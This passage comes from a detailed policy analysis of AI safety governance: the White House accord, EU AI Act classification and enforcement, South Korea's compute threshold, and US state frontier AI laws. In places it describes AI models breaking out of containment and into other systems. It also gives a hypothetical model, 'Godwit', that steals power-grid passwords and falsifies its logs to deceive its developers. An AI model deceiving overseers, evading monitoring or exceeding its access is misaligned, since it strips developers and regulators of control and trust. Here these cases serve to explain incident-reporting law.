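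- By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

The companies write the minimum standards. The White House statement says the signatories committed to having them in place, and it mentions no official who must draft or approve them. Whether the six companies will share one set is less clear. The word "internal" suggests that each may write its own, but under the Accord they meet to establish standards together. If the standards differ, the same result might pass at one company and fail at another. A common set would make results easier to compare, but the companies might settle on whatever the least careful of them already does.

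The schedule limits what the first review can find. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor could usefully criticize a weak draft in that time, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The committee's first meeting is due on the same day as the standards, so the committee may be able to confirm only that a team, an auditor and written standards exist. Evidence that the controls work would have to come later, and the White House announced no date for a completed audit.

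### Who should set the test

The main criticism of this arrangement is that developers write the standards they are audited against. Business Standard describes a recurring concern that the company building a powerful model is also the main judge of its safety, and sees the outside auditor as a partial remedy. The auditor helps because an outsider may notice a fault that the developer's staff have missed or have reasons to play down, but the company also chooses the auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the companies did not write. Audits under the Accord lack this protection, unlike audits required by state law.

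The administration believes responsibility should rest with the developer. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Trump favors letting the companies police themselves, and that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology.

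This view has a practical basis. A developer controls the training run, usually sees misbehavior first, and can stop a model within minutes, whereas a federal rule may take months to write. Developers can also revise their controls as models change. These are good reasons to make developers run the controls and answer for the results, but weaker reasons to let them decide what counts as a good enough result, since the government could set a minimum and let each company choose how to meet it.

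The administration has not always deferred to developers. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic considered the jailbreak of the model minor. The Force's warning about "inadequate corrective action" implies that officials will judge whether a company has done enough. The Force could therefore tell a developer that its response fell short even if the developer had satisfied its auditor and its board committee. Neither the Accord nor the warning states the standard the Force would apply.

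## Thresholds set by statute in the European Union and South Korea

The Super Intelligence Force has told American developers to report incidents promptly but has not specified which incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and it identifies these developers through a compute threshold, a list of factors and official judgment. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes duties above a compute threshold, but the legislature left the executive to set the threshold.

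### How the EU classifies a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. All developers of these models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data, but the strictest duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

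According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces a paragraph of the EU AI Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition covers only the few models that match the leader, and a developer would have to test its rivals' products to apply it. The Act therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's EO 14110. Unlike a company under that order, a developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

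Annex XIII lists seven criteria for models that the Commission designates itself. The first four in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output, such as text. The other three are benchmark results, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The annex presumes a high market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could designate a weak model with millions of users or a strong one with very few.

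| Step | Number | Listed factors | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities | None | Tools, indicators and benchmarks | Whether the model matches the most advanced ones |
| Presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Little |
| Notification | Two weeks | None | When a developer "knows" it will cross the line |
| Developer's counterargument | None | None | Whether the evidence is good enough |
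| Designation by the Commission | 10,000 business users, for one criterion | Seven criteria | How to weigh them |
| Reassessment | Six months' wait | The same seven criteria | Whether the new reasons are persuasive |
| Updating the threshold | None | Examples such as better algorithms and hardware | Whether an update is "necessary" |

### One model through the procedure

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that its model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which the Act presumes is met when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. If a French developer's board approves a plan on January 11, 2027, to train a general-purpose model called Dunlin with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission by January 25, before Dunlin has been trained.

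The developer sends the notice on January 22 and argues that Dunlin should be left out of the category. It will train the model on little computer code or biology, and expects it to be far behind the leading models at hacking and laboratory work. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. But under Article 52 the developer presents them with its notification, when it can offer only forecasts from smaller models. The article also allows a model above the threshold to be left out only "exceptionally".

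On March 19, the Commission rejects the argument as insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, so it could have come much later. Dunlin now counts as a model with systemic risk, and the Commission adds it to a public list. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. If the Commission had accepted the argument, the developer would have had only the ordinary duties that apply to general-purpose models.

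If training had taken only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption would not apply, and the developer could release Dunlin on June 1 without notifying anyone, unless it knew that the model had high-impact capabilities anyway. By September, 40,000 European businesses might be using it. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel could send an alert about Dunlin, and the Commission could then designate the model on November 2, based on the Annex XIII criteria.

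The developer can request reassessment from May 2, 2028, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission confirms the designation on July 3, 2028, the developer can make another request from January 3, 2029. Article 52 offers this reassessment only for models that the Commission designates itself, so a developer that failed to rebut the presumption can't request it.

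A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3 percent would be only €6 million. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers have no comparable hearing or appeal under EO 14409.

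### What the Code of Practice adds

Classification does not stop a developer from releasing its model, but it brings duties under Article 55. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarizes these as evaluating the model, including with adversarial tests, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act is fairly precise about which developers must reduce risk, but Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain.

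The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies some of the detail that the Act leaves out. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk examine four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define measurable levels of risk in a written framework, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. The developer still decides which risks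 are acceptable, much as signatories of the White House Accord decide what they intend their controls to do. But the AI Office reviews the framework and can dispute a lenient standard, whereas the Accord gives no official that role.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets specific deadlines, though someone must still judge whether an incident is serious. After learning of its model's involvement, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer that discovered a break-in on Monday and reported it on Friday would be on time, unless the break-in had shut down a power grid.

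Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, includes a detailed checklist because the assignment of responsibilities needed the most clarification. By then companies had been working with the Code for more than a year.

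### The first four months of enforcement

The duties began on August 2, 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safety measures and issue fines, and it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

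The Act allows a request for safety measures only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A restriction or recall has to meet only the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate. That wording would give an official assessing a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 little more guidance than "unacceptable risk" gave Lutnick.

In practice, the European Commission has been slow to escalate enforcement. It said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it would first hold technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers where those were not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

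Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on August 26.

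One set went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Several later reports merged the two, which made the safety inquiry look much larger than it was.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no reasons. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request receives another and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

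OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before these became public, officials said on July 31 (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

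On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Her account suggests that the reporting duty was only partly working. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, a problem that a reporting deadline cannot fix.

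By early December 2026, the Commission's only public enforcement steps were requests for information. It had announced no fines, findings of a breach, or restrictions on a model. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step.

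### Whether the Act covers a model before release

At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the duties to test models and report incidents may therefore not apply to a model that its developer is still testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

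Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. Article 52 supports her reading, because a developer must give notice as soon as it knows its model will meet the condition, which can be months before the model is released. That requirement would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported their incidents, although a cautious company might do so without accepting that it had to.

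The Commission's case is strongest for an early version of a product the developer plans to sell in Europe, and much weaker for a model a company builds only for its own research. A company could run such a model for years, and it might be more dangerous than anything the company sells.

### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems were trained with more than a certain cumulative amount of compute. The legislature chose compute as the measure and set the duties, but left the amount to a presidential decree.

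The decree sets the amount at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in EO 14110 and ten times the EU's. To meet the decree's criteria, a system must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose risks that could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The Korean threshold therefore works differently from the EU's. A European developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations falls into the regulated category unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. In South Korea, a model must exceed the threshold to be covered, but officials must also assess its technology and risk. Dunlin, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall outside the Korean rule without its developer having to make a case. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions.

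A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister, who can investigate violations and order corrections. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small sum for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could not come before late January 2027.

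A Korean presidential decree has more in common with an American agency rule than with an executive order. The constitution lets the president issue a decree, after cabinet discussion, on matters that a statute has specifically delegated. The ministry published a draft in November 2025 and took comments for 40 days. The final decree binds companies because the Act does, and a court can review whether the decree stays within the Act.

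This puts South Korea between the EU and the American orders. The president could raise the threshold to 10²⁷ without the National Assembly's approval, but he could not use Article 32 to require a licence for new models, because the legislature authorised only risk management and reporting. Biden set the same threshold as South Korea's current one, but had to base it on a statute about defense production. EO 14409 cites no statute for its secret threshold.

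### Objections to statutory tests

"Systemic risk" is about as broad as the wording in EO 14110. Harm to "society as a whole" could range from a failed power grid to a flood of misleading political messages, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether either risk was significant. Defenders of the Act can reply that a developer can tell whether it must notify the Commission by counting its training operations, without interpreting the phrase. The Commission also has to explain its decisions to the developer and, if challenged, to a court.

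That addresses much of the complaint about who is covered, but it gives developers less guidance on how far to reduce a risk. Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thinks uncertainty, including uncertainty about compliance standards, is a much worse problem for companies than regulation itself (UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*). Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, argues in the same article that regulation can move money and talent into other kinds of innovation, but only if the rules are as clear and simple as possible.

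Thresholds written into statutes also become outdated. Bertin Martens, Mariniello's colleague at Bruegel, expects hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ in the next few years and doubts that anyone knows how the AI Office will supervise them. By then the threshold will do little to identify models that match the most advanced ones, as the preamble intended. Each developer could try to rebut the presumption, but a unit of 36 people would struggle to examine 200 such claims.

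Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The official text of July 27, 2026 still had the original figure, so the Commission had not yet used this power.

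Martens complains more broadly that law can't keep up with the technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later, whereas EO 14409 gave officials 60 days to create a threshold. Legislators can move faster when they want to, as they did with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's other duties and took about eight months from proposal to law. Mariniello warns that loosening the rules in this way could weaken the law and still leave Europe behind the United States.

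Martens adds that some European startups already train their models in the United States, partly to avoid legal uncertainty. But the Act still applies to any models they sell in the EU, wherever they train them. Mariniello expects most companies to adapt their models to European rules because they want access to the large European market.

Delegation makes a statute's numbers easier to update than its definitions. The European Commission can raise the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act, and South Korea's president can change that country's threshold of 10²⁶ by decree. But if the EU's courts decide that the AI Act does not cover unreleased models, only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can extend the Act to those models.

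## State frontier AI laws, the order against them, and bills in Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but three states have their own laws for developers of frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it amended in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. These laws define their main terms at length. On December 11, 2025, Donald Trump signed EO 14365, which tells federal agencies to identify and act against "onerous" state AI laws but does not define "onerous."

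### The definitions the states share

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Joe Biden used in EO 14110.

Both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. EO 14110's interim trigger left open whether they count. To count as a foundation model under the two laws, a model must also be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so one trained only on DNA sequences would probably fall outside them however much compute it used.

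The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally used a compute-based definition and switched to revenue in its amendment. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and still not count as large. It would have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But if it failed to report an incident, the civil penalties in the New York and Illinois laws would not apply, because they cover only large developers.

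The laws define "catastrophic risk" partly with numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
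- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

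This is more exact than the definition in EO 14110. But the numbers apply to a future harm, so someone still has to estimate how likely it is and how much the model would contribute. For example, if a model raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack on a port from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, the laws do not settle whether that increase is "material".

### A standard each developer writes for itself

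All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it uses. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these subjects, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. In both states the developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. None of the three laws gives an agency the power to stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

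For example, a developer might promise in its framework not to release any model that can guide a novice through more than half the steps of making a pathogen. If its next model can guide a novice through 60 percent of them, releasing it would violate the framework and therefore the law. But the developer could raise its limit to 70 percent before the release. It would then have 30 days to publish the change with a justification, and neither New York nor Illinois sets a standard for how good that justification must be.

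Developers also choose their own targets under the White House Accord, but the state laws make it harder to lower those targets quietly. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, so readers could compare the 60 percent score with the old limit. It also violates the laws if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

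The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, compared with the EU's maximum of at least 3 percent.

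### Where the three laws differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
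| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The attorney general brings the main enforcement cases in each state. New York gives its new office more discretion than Illinois gives its agency. The New York office can write rules, and it may consider requiring more reports where that would help safety and transparency, such as on what happened after an incident.

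In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, contacts and major owners. This registration is a little like a licence, but neither law provides for an official to judge the model before accepting the statement. Large developers must also pay a share of the state's costs for the program, and a company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

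Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. California legislators dropped a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030 that was in an earlier version of SB 53 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and New York legislators dropped an audit requirement from the final text of the RAISE Act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Without audits, compliance with SB 53 depends on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

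From January 1, 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

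The developer picks the auditor, and the act does not require a state agency to approve or certify it. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But much of the audit compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, so, as under the Accord, an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose limits are far too permissive. The audit would at least catch a developer that ignores its published limits, the failure outsiders are least able to detect.

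### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model, Godwit, inside its own offices in California, New York and Illinois. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, 2027, its engineers establish that Godwit has been collecting passwords for a power company's control systems and has falsified its activity logs to hide this from them. They were not running a test designed to provoke such behavior. Nobody is hurt, and there is no power outage.

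New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Godwit plainly deceived its developer, and the developer could hardly deny that the catastrophic risk had grown, because a blackout could kill more than 50 people.

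In Illinois, the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 6. New York also allows 72 hours, counted from either that moment or a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and its law does not specify which prevails. If the company's safety committee made its formal determination on March 10, a lawyer might argue that the report was due on March 13. March 6 is the safer reading, because otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying the committee's meeting. California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Counted from the same Wednesday, that period ends on March 18.

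If the engineers found that people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the New York and Illinois laws would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The duty to report can also depend on location. If the developer had used Godwit only in California and Texas, New York's law would not apply, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Illinois law has a similar limit in its section on registration but not in its section on incident reports. Read literally, the section on incident reports would require the company to report to Illinois about a model that had never run there. A court might well read a territorial limit into that section, but the developer has only three days to decide whether to report.

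The definition also leaves out some serious events. If Godwit had hidden the theft of a toy shop's passwords, the deception would be the same but the link to catastrophic risk would be weak, and the developer could reasonably decide not to report it. If spies copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. A break-in at another company that caused $20 million in damage and no injuries would fall outside the first three categories, and outside the fourth unless the model had also deceived its developer. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured.

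Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. The public will instead get anonymized totals, starting in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

### What EO 14365 supplies in place of a definition

EO 14365 gave the commerce secretary until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation that "identifies onerous laws that conflict with the policy" of the order. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the policy is to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order doesn't specify what cost, number of hours or effect on investment makes a law onerous, or whether officials should weigh a law's benefits against its burden.

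The order comes closest to a definition in its list of what the evaluation must identify "at a minimum". The list includes laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs. The order cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, arguing that it may force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. None of the three frontier laws has a provision like this.

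The other category is laws that "may compel" developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. This could include the frontier laws, because they mostly require developers to publish and report information. An official could reasonably argue that a state can't make a company publish its opinion about whether its product might cause a catastrophe. But courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. A model's release date and supported languages are such facts. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to classify because it mixes test results with judgment.

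Outside these categories, "onerous" has no fixed meaning, which is the main objection to the order. For example, one official could call the Illinois audit onerous because no other state requires it and large developers must pay for it every year. Another could disagree because the expense is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, particularly one that has already promised an outside audit under the Accord. Both would be applying the order faithfully. A state legislator trying to write a safety law that the Commerce Department would accept therefore could not tell from the order's text which features to avoid.

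The phrase "conflict with the policy" does very little to narrow which state laws officials can call onerous. A national framework with minimal burdens did not exist when Trump signed the order, so officials had to judge state laws by whether they were consistent with an aim. EO 14179 used the same kind of test to review Biden's actions, but that was a review of the president's own branch of government. State legislatures do not answer to him, so calling their laws onerous cannot by itself repeal or suspend them.

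### The task force and the funding conditions

The order therefore relies on lawsuits and money. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. Under the order, the task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". The Commerce Department can refer laws to the task force, but the task force can challenge a law without a referral or a finding that the law is onerous.

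The order's policy helps the government choose whom to sue, but a judge would rule based on the Constitution and federal statutes, not on whether the state law is onerous. The frontier laws look fairly secure on those grounds. Preemption requires a valid federal rule that the state law conflicts with, but Commerce never finalized Biden's reporting rule, and EO 14409's framework is voluntary and unpublished.

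The interstate commerce argument is stronger, since a developer usually offers the same model in every state and a rule in one affects its business in all of them. But the Supreme Court took a narrow view of such claims in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farmers were outside California. Like the pork law, the frontier laws apply equally to local and out-of-state developers. The Illinois reporting section is the most vulnerable to this kind of challenge because it requires no connection with Illinois.

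The funding conditions could put pressure on a state without any ruling on its law. Under the order, states with laws identified as onerous lose access to federal broadband program funds not used for building networks. The order applies this condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Courts have held, including over sanctuary cities in 2018, that Congress controls the conditions on federal spending, so the Commerce Department would have to find its authority in the broadband statute.

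For other discretionary grants, the order told agencies to consider a wider condition that does not use the word "onerous". A state could lose a grant for enacting any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, but could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. In Illinois, such an agreement would leave developers with little risk of being penalized under the state's law, because only the attorney general can sue for its main civil penalties and private citizens cannot sue for violations.

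New York and Illinois were the next two states to enact frontier AI laws, despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. According to IAPP, it was the first major state AI law to pass after the order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the administration. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and the Senate passed it nearly unanimously.

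### The case for one national standard

The administration argues that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups. It also objects to states regulating beyond their borders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the resulting rules inconsistent and costly.

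The argument about startups is weak against these three laws, because they impose the expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about inconsistency has some merit. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "a de facto national framework" coming from the states. Both descriptions fit, because a developer can use one definition of a frontier model and probably one published framework in all three states, but needs separate procedures for reporting, registration and audits.

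A large developer can deal with the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. But that strengthens the constitutional complaint, because Illinois legislators would then be setting the terms for a company whose staff and customers are mostly elsewhere. Congress is the obvious body to set a national rule, and supporters of the state laws largely agree. Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Gavin Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

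The two sides disagree about what should happen until a national standard exists. The administration wants to restrain the states in the meantime. If it succeeded against the frontier laws, developers would have no binding duty in the United States to publish a safety framework or report an incident of this kind for an unknown period.

### What Congress could put in their place

Congress has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A draft of EO 14365 leaked that November and then apparently stalled while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Members of both parties criticized the two moratorium attempts, and some governors resisted them.

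The order directs two White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Their proposal must not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on AI data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions do not cover catastrophic risk, though the advisers may add more. They apply only to the proposed legislation, so the litigation task force can still challenge a child safety law.

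One part of the order could lead to preemption of state laws without new legislation. It directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers. Its statutes deal mainly with telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, so a court might well find that it lacks that power.

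In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing before release. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part and giving the department the information it requested. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, far more than any of the state penalties.

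The senators' bill would create the mandatory review that EO 14409 disclaims. To release a model, a developer would have to take part in the program, but the model would not have to reach a particular score. A developer that cooperated could therefore deploy a model that did badly, unless another law prohibited it. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. If this Congress does not enact a bill by January 3, 2027, the bill lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026.

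New York and Illinois have already prepared for a federal statute. Each lets a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. New York allows this only for incident reporting. The federal reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers must send the state copies of their reports. Illinois would allow it for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

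If Congress passed a law with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and no audit requirement, New York could accept it for incident reports, but Illinois could not accept it at all. Developers would still have to meet all of Illinois's existing requirements unless Congress had expressly preempted the state's law.

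## How courts treated the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

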